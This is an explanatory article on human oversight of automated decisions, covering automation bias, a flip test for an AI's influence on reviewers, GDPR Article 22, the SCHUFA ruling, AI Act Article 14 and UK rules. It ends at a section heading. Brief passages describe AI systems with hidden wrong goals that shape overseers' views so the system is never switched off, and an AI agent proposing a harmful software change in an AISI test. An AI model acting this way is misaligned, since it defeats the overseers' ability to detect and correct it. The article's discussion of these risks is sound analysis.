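# Human oversight of AI decisions, and whether the people who oversee still judge independently

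## What a human in the loop is, and what independent judgment would mean

Human oversight of automated decisions means that people monitor a machine, check its output, and correct or stop it when something goes wrong. Banks, hospitals, police forces and welfare offices use software that scores people or recommends how to treat them, and a common response to the risks is to have a person review the output before it takes effect. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), asks for at least one human operator who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. This person may approve the system's output or override it by departing from its recommendation.

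Human review protects people only if the reviewer judges independently. If the reviewer would have approved whatever the machine recommended, the organisation has only the machine's judgment, even though a person signed off on it.

### In the loop, on the loop, over the loop

With a human in the loop, a person must approve or make each decision before it takes effect. Someone who asks an AI assistant to book a flight, and has to press "confirm" before it pays, is in the loop. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person monitors it and can step in, like a driver whose car steers and brakes itself on the motorway. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls a third arrangement "over the loop", where the person sets objectives and looks at overall results. For example, a salon owner who asks a coding agent (an AI system that writes and runs software over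 many steps) for a booking page decides what the page must do, and the agent works out how. Anthropic found the same division of work in an analysis of about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, from October 2025 to April 2026.

The practical difference is what happens when the person does nothing. No flight is booked if the traveller never presses "confirm", whereas the car keeps going if the driver daydreams. The salon owner never sees most of the individual choices, so doing nothing about them doesn't count as a decision.

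*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) distinguishes three origins of the phrase "human in the loop" by the person's job. In aviation, the human prevents unintended harm. In autonomous weapons, the human authorises consequential actions. In machine learning, the human's responses are used to train the model further.

Anderson and Fort (2022), in *Human Where?*, traced the term "human in the loop" to 1950s work on missile fire control. The engineers treated the operator as a component of the system, hardly as a safeguard, and wanted that component's behaviour to be "no more complex than that of a simple amplifier". Usage has been loose since then. Some publications write "over the loop" for what others call "on the loop", and an expert group of the European Commission added "human in command" in 2019 for someone who can also decide when and in what situations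 to use the system.

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, would rather drop the "human in the loop" metaphor. A robot has a real loop because its sensors send information to a controller, which sends instructions back to its motors, and a person can be placed somewhere along that path. A decision about someone's benefits or mortgage has no such return path. They object that the phrase makes a product look safe without specifying what the human sees, when the human can act, or whether acting changes anything. The warning seems right, but the vocabulary is too widespread to avoid, and it does at least establish who has to act before a decision takes effect.

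### Deciding and advising

A system decides when its output takes effect without further human choice, and advises when a person considers its recommendation and makes the final decision. The distinction is clear in principle, and it matters because European data protection law has special rules for decisions based solely on automated processing.

In practice, the line between advice and decision is unclear, partly because the software has already decided which data count and what to infer from them before it makes a recommendation. The person who receives the recommendation may then accept it with too little checking, even when other evidence contradicts it, a tendency known as automation bias. The EDPS argues that where an operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the process is in effect automated, and borrows the term "quasi-automation" for this. Its example is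 a tool that police in Durham, England, deployed in 2017 to sort suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final say over custody or rehabilitation, but they frequently followed the tool.

The same problem arose in a court case about lending. In *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) announced its judgment on SCHUFA, a German company that supplies credit scores. SCHUFA did not lend money, and the bank formally made each decision, but the court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision where the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, the court noted that a poor score led to refusal "in almost all cases". Verfassungsblog (2023) adds that the judges took this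 description of the bank's practice from the court that had referred the case to them.

Both examples rely on how often people went along with the machine, which is weaker evidence of deference than it seems. Police officers who follow a risk tool may be deferring to it, or they may have read the same criminal record and independently reached the same view. Telling these apart requires a different kind of test.

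### A loan officer with a recommendation on the screen

A baker asks a bank for €40,000 to buy a second oven. The bakery has traded for six years and has never missed a payment, but its takings fall by half every winter. A careful loan officer could approve or refuse this loan and defend either decision to a colleague. The bank has bought an AI system, which recommends refusing the loan because the bakery's income is unstable. The officer sees this recommendation before seeing the baker's file.

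An AI system's lean is the option it favours when more than one is defensible. Here the system leans towards refusal, and that lean can influence the officer at four points.

The recommendation can change what the officer sees in the file. It mentions unstable income, so the officer uses most of the available ten minutes to read the winter accounts closely and only skims the six years of payments.

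Seeing an AI system's recommendation first can change what a loan officer believes. If the system recommends "refuse", the officer may put the chance of default at one in five, when they would have said one in ten after reading the same accounts without the recommendation. Mitchell and colleagues describe this as anchoring, in which people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision when they see it before forming their own. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) calls this order a procedural weakness because it leaves the person solely responsible for telling good advice from bad.

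The lean can also change what the officer wants, though probably slowly. Suppose the officer took the job to help small businesses and accepted that a few loans would go wrong. After a year of recommendations that treat every possible loss as a reason to refuse, the officer may come to care more about a clean record than about helping the bakery. This is preference shaping, a change in what a person wants that comes from interaction with a system. A preference is a ranking of outcomes, such as thinking it better to lose a little money than to turn away a sound business, while a belief is a view about how things are, such as that the baker will probably repay. Better default statistics could correct an officer's mistaken belief without changing the new preference.

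Finally, what the officer approves can differ from everything before it. The officer may think the loan is sound, want to grant it, and still click "refuse". The EDPS observes that operators hesitate to override a system because they fear the consequences if its recommendation later proves correct. An officer who refuses the baker can point to the machine's recommendation, but one who approves the loan against it has to explain the decision alone if the bakery fails.

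*The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) describes how a person can remain responsible for the final decision while the system redistributes "attention, confidence, and responsibility" around it. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) takes four requirements for an effective overseer from earlier work: causal power, epistemic access (roughly, knowing enough about the system and the situation), self-control and fitting intentions. A bank can guarantee causal power by putting an override button on the screen, but the redistribution still affects the other three.

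Some of this influence may be legitimate. Persuasion means changing someone's belief or choice through any communication, including good arguments. Manipulation bypasses a person's reasoning or exploits weaknesses in it, though its exact definition is disputed. If the system changes the officer's mind with the true and relevant fact that two similar bakeries nearby closed last winter, it has persuaded the officer and helped the bank. Flashing a red banner because red banners get compliance is much closer to manipulation.

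The loan officer is also doing two jobs at once. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) distinguish the person who carries out a task with an AI system from the person who oversees that work. In their hospital example, a radiologist reads a scan with the software's help and a senior radiologist audits the diagnoses. The loan officer uses the recommendation to get through the day's files but is also the bank's check on it, and hurrying to finish the files makes that check weaker.

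### The flip test

If the bank's records show that officers agreed with the software on 82% of files, the software may still have had no influence on them. Suppose the software recommends approval for nine applicants in ten, and officers who never saw the recommendation would also approve nine in ten. The two would then agree on 82% of files by chance alone (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). They would agree more often still if both responded to the same evidence, as one would hope.

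A better test changes one thing only. Hold the evidence fixed, flip the machine's lean, and see whether the choice flips. The baker's file stays as it was, down to the last invoice, but the screen now opens with "approve, strong payment history". If the officer who would have refused now approves, the lean settled the matter. Independent judgment, in the sense that matters for oversight, is judgment that responds to the evidence and to the person's own aims, and would not flip merely because the machine's lean did. (What makes an aim a person's own is a further question, on which philosophical accounts of autonomy divide.)

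Nobody can run this test on one officer and one file, because the officer cannot read the file for the first time twice. The workable version needs a group. A coin toss decides, for each officer, which way the machine leans, and the gap between the two groups in the share choosing a given option estimates the lean's effect, as Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, explains. The coin toss matters because it cuts any connection between the lean and the merits of the case. Calling the two options A and B, the measure is:

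Influence of the lean = P(choose A when the machine favours A) − P(choose A when the machine favours B)

Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, call this result the flip rate and measure it in percentage points. Zero means the lean made no difference on average, and 100 means it determined every choice. They found a flip rate of 72 points in an Anthropic trial with professional analysts.

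The same result can also appear as a rate of agreement, and the two numbers are easy to confuse. Write *a* for the first probability in the formula and *b* for the second. When the machine favours A, people agree with it by choosing A, with probability *a*. When it favours B, they agree by choosing B, with probability 1 − *b*. If the leans are balanced, so that the machine favours each option half the time, overall agreement is the average of the two:

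½*a* + ½(1 − *b*) = ½ + ½(*a* − *b*)

So agreement is 50% plus half the influence. An influence of 72 points gives an agreement of 50 + 72/2, or 86%. The table shows this calculation for 200 imaginary loan officers, 100 for each lean.

| Approve when the machine favours approval | Approve when the machine favours refusal | Influence of the lean | Agreement with the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0 points | 50% |
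| 86 of 100 | 14 of 100 | 72 points | 86% |
| 92 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 72 points | 86% |
| 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 100 points | 100% |

Officers in the third row approve more loans than those in the second, but both measures are the same for the two groups. Officers in the first row ignore the machine completely and still agree with it half the time, which matters when reading headlines about agreement rates. If no officer goes against the machine just to oppose it, then 72 in every 100 would follow its recommendation whichever way it went, and 28 would make the same choice regardless. The recommendation matches the choice of half of those 28, so the total agreement rate is 72 plus 14, or 86%.

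A high value shows dependence on the machine, not error. Both answers to the baker were defensible, so an officer who changes answers to match the machine has not made a mistake in either case. Where a question does have a right answer, dependence may even be sensible, since someone who follows a very accurate system will usually be right. A low value doesn't prove good judgment either, because an officer who refuses every applicant scores zero. Checking for that requires the reverse experiment, in which the lean stays fixed and the evidence changes. An officer who still refuses the baker after the winter slump is removed from the accounts is influenced by neither the machine nor the file.

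The number also doesn't distinguish persuasion from manipulation. A machine's case for approval will naturally cite the payment history, and a case for refusal will cite the winters. An officer who finds each case convincing when shown it alone may have reasoned well both times, but only from the half of the argument presented.

A lean in the software matters even when the options are close, because it pushes many decisions the same way. For a single loan, an officer who is torn does no worse by following the software than by tossing a coin. But if 500 officers at a bank let the same software break their ties, and it leans against seasonal businesses, those businesses will lose nearly every close call without anyone at the bank having decided that they should. Coin tosses would have split those cases about evenly.

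## Why people want a human to decide, and what the law requires

There are six main arguments for having a person review or make a decision that a machine could make alone. Policies often group them under the word "oversight", but they require different things of the person. The arguments about catching errors and handling unfamiliar cases hold only if the person judges accurately. The other four can hold even if the person is no better than the machine at the task, or somewhat worse.

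### Catching errors and handling unfamiliar cases

The most common argument is about mistakes:

1. The machine gets some cases wrong.
2. A reviewer will notice and correct some of those mistakes.
3. The reviewer will do less damage than that by overriding recommendations that were right.
4. So decisions will be better with a reviewer than without one.

*Better together?* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) gives border control as an example. Software searches airline passenger records for possible criminals, but it only produces probabilities, so police officers review the results before investigating anyone further.

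This argument depends on the reviewer's accuracy. Suppose a bank's software is wrong about 5 loan files in every 100. A loan officer who corrects 3 of those but overturns 4 of the 95 correct recommendations leaves the bank with 6 mistakes instead of 5.

One objection is that people are inconsistent and biased too. Two officers may give the same baker different answers, and one officer may treat two similar bakers differently because of their accents. A scoring formula may well be biased, but it applies the same rule to every file. The EDPS quotes a warning from the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof and colleagues that combining people with machines can produce "the worst of both worlds", for instance when human bias undermines the software's consistency.

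Still, a reviewer who is less accurate than the software overall can improve its decisions if the two make different mistakes and the reviewer knows when to step in. An officer who grew up near the bakery may know that its takings recover every spring. That advantage disappears if the recommendation has already shaped how the officer reads the file, because the officer then repeats the software's mistakes. Experimental results on how often reviewers help are mixed.

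A narrower argument concerns only the unusual cases:

1. Designers build and test a system for the conditions they expect.
2. Some real cases fall outside those conditions.
3. A person can recognise such a case and work out what to do from general knowledge.
4. So a person should be ready to take over.

The EDPS describes a welfare system processing an applicant whose income records conflict with the income they declared, or who has no documents to prove hardship. The human reviewer has to be accurate only in unusual cases like these, and can be worse than the software in all others.

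But somebody has to notice that a case is strange. The EDPS warns that systems often cannot detect the limits of their own abilities, so nobody should assume that they will hand over control in time. In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot failed to detect a white truck crossing a highway against a bright sky, so it could not warn the driver about the truck, and the crash was fatal.

This argument also gets weaker as systems improve. A scoring formula cannot consider a letter explaining that a burst pipe closed the bakery for a month, but a current language model can read the letter and adjust its recommendation.

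### Value judgments that data cannot settle

1. Some decisions depend on how much weight to give to different things that people care about, and data cannot settle those weights.
2. People with the authority to set the weights should be the ones who set them.
3. If the machine decides, its lean sets them instead.
4. So a person with that authority should decide.

With better data, the bank could learn how likely the baker is to repay, but it would still have to decide how many bad loans are worth accepting to keep one sound bakery open. Legislators also leave many questions of this kind open. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that the EU's main law on AI gives no specific guidance on which types or degrees of unequal treatment are unacceptable, and so relies on local human judgment.

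The person doesn't have to be accurate here, because there is no single correct answer. But this seems to be a reason for people to set the policy, and not obviously for a person to make each decision. The bank's directors could decide how much risk to accept, build that into the software and treat every bakery alike, which seems fairer than letting the decision depend on the temperaments of 500 officers. A defender of case-by-case review can reply that no policy anticipates every conflict of values, so whoever handles the file will still have to weigh some of them.

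That reply assumes that the officers weigh the considerations themselves. If they simply adopt the software's output, its developer has decided how much each consideration counts, and nobody gave the developer the authority to do so.

### Someone to hold responsible

1. When a decision wrongs someone, somebody should have to answer for it and put it right.
2. A machine cannot do this.
3. A person can fairly answer for a decision only if they understood it and had control over it.
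4. So a person who understands and controls the decision should take part in it.

Corrêa and colleagues connect this to the purposes of legal liability, which are to compensate victims and deter people from causing harm. An AI system has no legal personality, so a court cannot order it to pay, and the threat of paying does not deter it. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) calls the resulting problem a "responsibility gap" and presents meaningful human control as a possible way to close it. In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set two conditions for such control, which Crick summarises in *Human rights in the loop* (2026). The system should respond to relevant human reasons, and its behaviour should be traceable to people who understand their role and can bear responsibility for the consequences.

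A person is answerable for a decision whether or not it was correct. A doctor who confirms a wrong diagnosis is just as answerable as one who confirms a right one, and having someone answerable arguably matters more to the patient who was misdiagnosed.

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish raised the best-known objection in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the person nearest to an automated system takes the blame when it fails, despite having little control over it, which protects the technology and the company behind it. One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice had blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot had disconnected, so the pilots suddenly had to fly a plane whose instruments confused them. They received much of the blame for the crash.

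A loan officer with ten minutes per file is in a similar position. If the bank wrongly refuses the baker, it can point out that a trained employee made the final decision. The EDPS warns organisations against including a human as "a means to deflect accountability". Companies can also deflect accountability onto each other. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, found that large technology companies have too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, and that these organisations are often less powerful and worse placed to find the risks.

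Elish's objection is decisive against putting a powerless person next to a machine and calling that person responsible. It also shows that a signature proves very little about who was in control. But it doesn't refute the argument above, which requires the person to have understanding and control. If the loan officer lacks them, the argument implies that responsibility belongs with the managers who set the ten-minute limit and the developers who built the recommendation.

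### The claim to be heard

1. When a decision seriously affects someone, that person should have the chance to give their side.
2. Hearing them properly means understanding their reasons and being willing to change the decision because of them.
3. Only another person can do this.
4. So the affected person should be able to reach a human.

Corrêa and colleagues imagine a teacher whose student keeps failing exams. Software might just record the marks, but the teacher talks to the student, learns that they have an undiagnosed learning disability or have to care for younger siblings, and offers a later deadline or a different kind of assessment.

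A hearing from the teacher can be valuable to the student even if the teacher grades no more accurately than the software. The teacher doesn't have to approve every mark in advance, because a good appeal afterwards would also give the student a hearing. This makes the argument's requirements easier to meet than those of most of the others.

The weakest step in this argument is the claim that only a person can hear someone. A chatbot could ask the baker about the winter accounts, follow up on the answers and change its recommendation, and it would have more than ten minutes to do so. Some people might prefer that to a bored official. The usual reply is that being heard is partly a matter of respect, which people owe each other and a machine cannot give on their behalf. Whether or not that reply is convincing, whoever hears the person must at least be able to change the outcome. A sympathetic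 clerk with no authority does not meet this requirement, and neither does a reviewer who listens carefully but accepts the system's recommendation regardless.

### The power to correct an AI whose goals are wrong

The last argument concerns AI systems in general more than individual decisions:

1. An AI system may have goals that differ from those its developers intended, and tests may not reveal this.
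2. If people can still notice the problem and stop or change the system, they can recover from the mistake.
3. If they have given up that power, they may not be able to get it back.
4. So people should keep it, at least until they have good reason to trust the system's goals.

This argument holds even if the AI is better than people at every task, because a very capable system with the wrong goals would be more dangerous than an incompetent one. The people overseeing the system have to recognise when something has gone badly wrong, but they don't have to outperform it.

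The concern has become more pressing as AI companies use AI to build their next models. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, described this in a November 2026 letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham (excerpted in Byrne, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026). The institute also said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

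Even if all of this is right, it may not justify having an officer review every loan file. The power to correct an AI system belongs mainly to whoever can retrain it or switch it off. Loan officers contribute only if they report a strange pattern of refusals and someone with that power takes the report seriously. The people with that power may also have bad goals, so keeping it in human hands is not enough to ensure safety. The reason to keep it there anyway is that people have long experience of restraining other people, through elections and courts for example, and much less experience of restraining machines.

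The argument also depends, more than most, on the machine not influencing its overseers. If a system with the wrong goals can affect whether they think anything is wrong, they may never want to use the off switch, even though they still have it.

### Green's objection to oversight policies

Ben Green objects to policies that require human oversight. Green reviewed 41 policies for *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). According to Crick's summary, the policies often assume that people can perform oversight functions that, on the evidence, they cannot perform reliably. The policies may then give false reassurance about flawed or controversial systems.

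Suppose a city wants to buy software for detecting benefit fraud, but the software often accuses innocent people. The city might fail to defend the software itself, but an oversight policy lets it promise that an official will check every accusation. If the official cannot tell false accusations from true ones, the policy could leave people worse off, because it helps the city buy the software without protecting anyone from its errors.

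The EDPS gives an example of oversight that had no power. In 2020 Ofqual, the exams regulator for England, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but it had no authority to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

Human reviewers can do more than catch errors. Crootof and colleagues list other roles, including justifying decisions, providing accountability and slowing the process down, and a reviewer who catches few errors may still fill some of these. That doesn't help the imaginary city, which promised its residents that the official would catch the errors. Corrêa and colleagues accept that reviewers may rely too much on the machine or lack time and knowledge, but think the extra safeguard is still preferable, at least from a regulator's point of view.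 This seems to overlook that an extra safeguard can do harm if it replaces a better one.

Green's objection is strongest against rules that only require a person to be present. It is weaker against rules that require evidence that the person makes a difference, which is close to what Green proposes instead. The legal tests differ in how close they come to requiring such evidence.

### GDPR Article 22 and the SCHUFA case

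Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" if those decisions have legal effects on them or affect them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply where the decision is necessary for a contract with that person, where a law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or where the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must still let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

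Human review has two roles, as LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a guide from London's public-sector innovation office, explains for the UK's version of the law. If a person reviews the case before the decision is made, the decision may not count as "solely" automated, and Article 22 then doesn't apply. Where Article 22 does apply, one of its safeguards is having a person reconsider the case afterwards. The first role gives organisations an incentive to claim that a human was involved. Regulators have tried to define when that claim is true, and the Dutch data protection authority consulted on the question in *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025).

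The SCHUFA judgment of December 2023 (case C-634/21), which treated a credit score as the decision itself, shows how the test works. A German bank refused a loan to an applicant, called OQ in the court papers, after SCHUFA supplied a poor credit score. OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held and asked it to erase some entries OQ thought were wrong. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but treated the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also argued that it only informed lenders, who made the decisions. The data protection authority of the state of Hesse declined to act on OQ's complaint, so OQ went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice whether Article 22 covered the score.

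Article 22 applied only if there was a decision, it rested solely on automated processing, and it affected OQ significantly. The Court of Justice read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating the probability that someone will repay. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling, which is a form of automated processing. The score affected OQ significantly because the bank relied on it heavily.

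The judges also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal had counted as the decision, SCHUFA would have told OQ that it had decided nothing and so had nothing to explain. The bank could not have explained the score either, because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

The judgment still allowed credit scoring, but SCHUFA needed one of the exceptions, and the Wiesbaden court had to check whether German law provided one. The judges set no figure for how strongly a lender must rely on a score. A bank can plausibly argue that it makes its own decisions if its officers often depart from the score for reasons in the file, but it will find that hard if they almost never do. The baker could use this only when borrowing in their own name, because the GDPR protects individuals, not companies.

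### Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 requires providers, the companies that develop AI systems, to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. High-risk systems include many of those used in education, asylum and the credit scoring of individuals. The oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Reviewers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. Under Article 26, the deployer (the organisation that uses the system, such as a bank) must assign this work to people with the necessary competence.

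The rules are stricter for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Under *Article 14*, a deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers who consider this requirement disproportionate can lift it for police, migration, border and asylum authorities.

Article 14 also names automation bias and requires the provider to enable reviewers to "remain aware" of "the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on the output. Laux and Ruschemeier believe this is the first provision of EU law to mention a cognitive bias, but they are critical of it. Awareness is a weak requirement, since an officer can know about automation bias and still follow the system's output. The duty also falls on the wrong company, or at least on too few companies. The provider has to enable awareness,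 but the bias appears at the bank, which decides how many files an officer must finish in a day.

Enforcement is also difficult. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that proving automation bias in a given case requires knowing what the unbiased decision would have been, and often nobody knows. Measuring the influence of the lean across many officers would avoid this problem because it doesn't depend on knowing the right answer, but Article 14 does not require anyone to do this.

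None of these duties applies yet. The EU postponed them in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which cites delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026), the rules for listed high-risk uses, including credit scoring, will apply from 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned. The rules for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, will apply from 2 August 2028. The postponement did not change the wording of Article 14.

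### "Meaningful human involvement" in the UK

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces Article 22 with four new articles. Article 22A treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision", as LOTI's *Humans in the Loop* quotes the bill. Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision was reached through profiling. Article 22B restricts automated decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. For significant automated decisions, Article 22C requires safeguards that give people information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it. Article 22D lets ministers specify by regulation what does or does not count as meaningful involvement.

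The new rules are looser than the EU's. Unless sensitive data is involved, an organisation no longer needs one of three exceptions to automate a significant decision, but it must provide the safeguards. Whether a human was meaningfully involved now mostly determines whether the affected person gets those safeguards.

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), sets out a practical test in *Meaningful human involvement*. The person must have real influence over the decision before it takes effect, and the authority, discretion and competence to change it. Someone who just applies the system's output without considering whether it was appropriate doesn't count. When the ICO looked at automated recruitment tools, it found that most employers believed they were using the software for decision support, but the evidence indicated that the tools were making solely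 automated decisions. These employers seem to have given themselves the kind of false reassurance that Green describes.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights went further in its report of 14 September 2026, saying that "the mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough". In Crick's paraphrase, the committee wants reviewers to be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view that isn't simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, chief scientific adviser at a UK government department but writing in a personal capacity, adds that reviewers also need permission, practical power and enough time to act on that view.

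The difference between the ICO's test and the committee's is important. Take a loan officer who has full authority to override the software, understands lending and thinks about every file, but whose answer on close cases would flip if the recommendation did. This officer could well pass the ICO's test and would fail the committee's. (The ICO's *Human review* guidance does tell organisations to use independent reviewers. It mentions this together with their ability to influence senior decisions, which suggests independence from managers more than independence from the software.)

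The committee's standard is not law. The committee recommended a dedicated AI bill and a new regulator. *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that it also recommended a ban on developing very powerful systems that risk causing widespread and very serious harm, including through a capacity to evade human control. The government had two months to respond, but according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*, the deadline passed without any commitments.

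Burnham discussed human control of AI with a committee of senior MPs on 30 November 2026. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) records the principle that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". Burnham wants other countries to agree to this principle in a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. The compact would also cover openness about risks, independent checks on developers and public benefit. It is a proposal for international negotiation and gives the baker no new rights.

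Burnham's main worry was AI that improves itself without human direction, so the statement belongs with the argument for keeping the power to correct AI. The statement's first condition is that AI does what people want, and that people can tell when it is going wrong and step in. An AI system could meet the first part of this condition by changing what people want.

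## When a human reviewer makes decisions better or worse

The more accurate the machine, the fewer mistakes a reviewer can correct and the more correct recommendations they can wrongly overturn. Simple algebra shows how good a reviewer has to be to correct more mistakes than they introduce.

### The override formula

Let *a* now be the probability that the machine is right. The reviewer corrects a share *h* of its errors and wrongly overturns a share *f* of its correct outputs. A final decision is right if the machine was right and the reviewer left its output alone, which has probability *a*(1 − *f*), or if the machine was wrong and the reviewer corrected it, which has probability (1 − *a*)*h*. Adding the two gives:

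Final accuracy = *a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*h*

Without the reviewer, accuracy would be *a*. The reviewer adds (1 − *a*)*h* and takes away *af*, so review improves accuracy only if the addition is larger than the loss. Rearranging gives the condition:

*h*/*f* > *a*/(1 − *a*)

The right-hand side is the number of correct outputs per error. If the machine produces nine correct outputs per error, the reviewer has to be more than nine times as likely to correct an error as to overturn a correct output.

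Suppose the bank's software is right on 90% of loan files, and a loan officer corrects 40% of its errors but overturns 5% of its correct recommendations. Accuracy falls from 90% to 89.5% (0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.895). If the officer overturns only 3% of the correct recommendations, accuracy rises to 91.3%, even though the officer is no better at finding mistakes.

With software that is right 99% of the time, *h*/*f* must exceed 99. The table shows how quickly the requirement grows for an officer who always catches 40% of errors.

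| Machine's accuracy | *h*/*f* must exceed | Correct outputs the officer can afford to overturn |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.5 | under 26.7% |
| 80% | 4 | under 10% |
| 90% | 9 | under 4.4% |
| 99% | 99 | under 0.4% |
| 99.9% | 999 | under 0.04% |

The table probably overstates the officer's performance, because *h* is likely to fall as the machine improves. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites evidence that human inspectors disproportionately miss rare targets. It also cites a related analysis by Bastani and Cachon, in which employers have to pay supervisors more to stay vigilant as AI becomes more accurate.

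The errors that remain may also be harder to spot. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check emissions figures supposedly extracted from company reports by an AI. The researchers wrote the figures themselves so that they could plant errors. People caught 82% of errors such as confused digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the reporting rules. If a better model stops confusing digits but still misunderstands the rules, *a* goes up and *h* drops towards 31%.

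People who distrusted AI did better in this experiment. They rejected more of the correct figures but missed fewer errors, and their overall accuracy was higher. This is not a reason for banks to hire sceptics, because four of the seven scored figures were wrong. With so many errors, *h*/*f* only had to exceed 0.75 for a reviewer to improve accuracy, which favoured suspicious reviewers. The same sceptics could easily reduce the accuracy of a system that is right 95% of the time.

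A person's *h* can also change with how the AI presents information. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026), participants had to identify the legal provision that applied to illegal online content. When the AI was wrong, people who saw a conventional explanation of its answer chose correctly in 46% of cases, compared with 74% for people who used "evaluative AI", which offers evidence for and against the options. With software that is right 90% of the time, that difference would raise the share of correct outputs a reviewer can overturn before review lowers overall accuracy from about 5% to 8%.

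A bank will struggle to estimate *h* and *f* from its ordinary records. It learns which approved loans default, but not whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

### When some mistakes cost more than others

The formula counts every mistake equally, but few organisations should. Suppose the bank's software recommends approving 1,000 loans, of which 900 are sound and 100 will default. The officer who corrects 40% of errors and overturns 5% of correct recommendations stops 40 bad loans and refuses 45 sound ones. Accuracy falls from 90% to 89.5%. But if each default costs the bank €20,000 and each refused sound loan costs it €4,000 in lost interest, the officer saves the bank €800,000 and loses it €180,000. The bank is €620,000 better off, before the officer's pay.

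In general, review is worth having, before paying for the reviewer's time, if:

*h*/*f* > *a*/(1 − *a*) × (cost of overturning a correct output ÷ cost of leaving an error)

In this example a wrongly refused loan costs one fifth as much as a default, so the required ratio falls from 9 to 1.8, and the officer's ratio of 8 easily meets it. But the answer depends on whose costs the calculation includes. A sound bakery that can't buy its second oven may lose far more than €4,000, and the bank has little reason to count that loss.

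Review is easiest to justify where an error could be disastrous and an unnecessary refusal does little harm. During a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, a human reviewer refused to approve a harmful change that an AI agent had proposed to a public software project, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). A reviewer in that position could reject many harmless changes for each harmful one and still be well worth having.

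This defence of review assumes that people catch the serious errors. *Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) reports an experiment that gives some reason to doubt this. The researchers asked 292 people in Switzerland, mostly students, to predict how American high school pupils had ranked in a maths test. For each of 20 pupils, participants saw a short profile and a recommended answer from either a statistical model or another person. A random group of 108 had to submit the recommendation unchanged, while the other 184 could adjust it.

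The adjustments made the predictions slightly worse, raising the average error from 17.4 to 18.0 percentiles. Participants also adjusted the recommendations with the largest errors less often than the rest (60% compared with 64%), and by smaller amounts.

An innocent explanation for this may be that participants saw only the nine facts about each pupil that the model used. The model goes badly wrong on pupils whose results don't fit their profiles, and a person who has only the profile can't tell which pupils those are. A loan officer who can telephone the baker is in a better position. A bank should worry more that participants who could adjust the recommendations were more confident in their predictions, even though those predictions were less accurate. The option to adjust also made people 7 percentage points more likely to choose the model over the human adviser. *Putting a Human in the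 Loop*, Sele and Chugunova's summary of the experiment for Oxford Law Blogs, describes this as a trade-off between getting people to use an algorithm and getting accurate decisions from it.

### What the pooled experiments found

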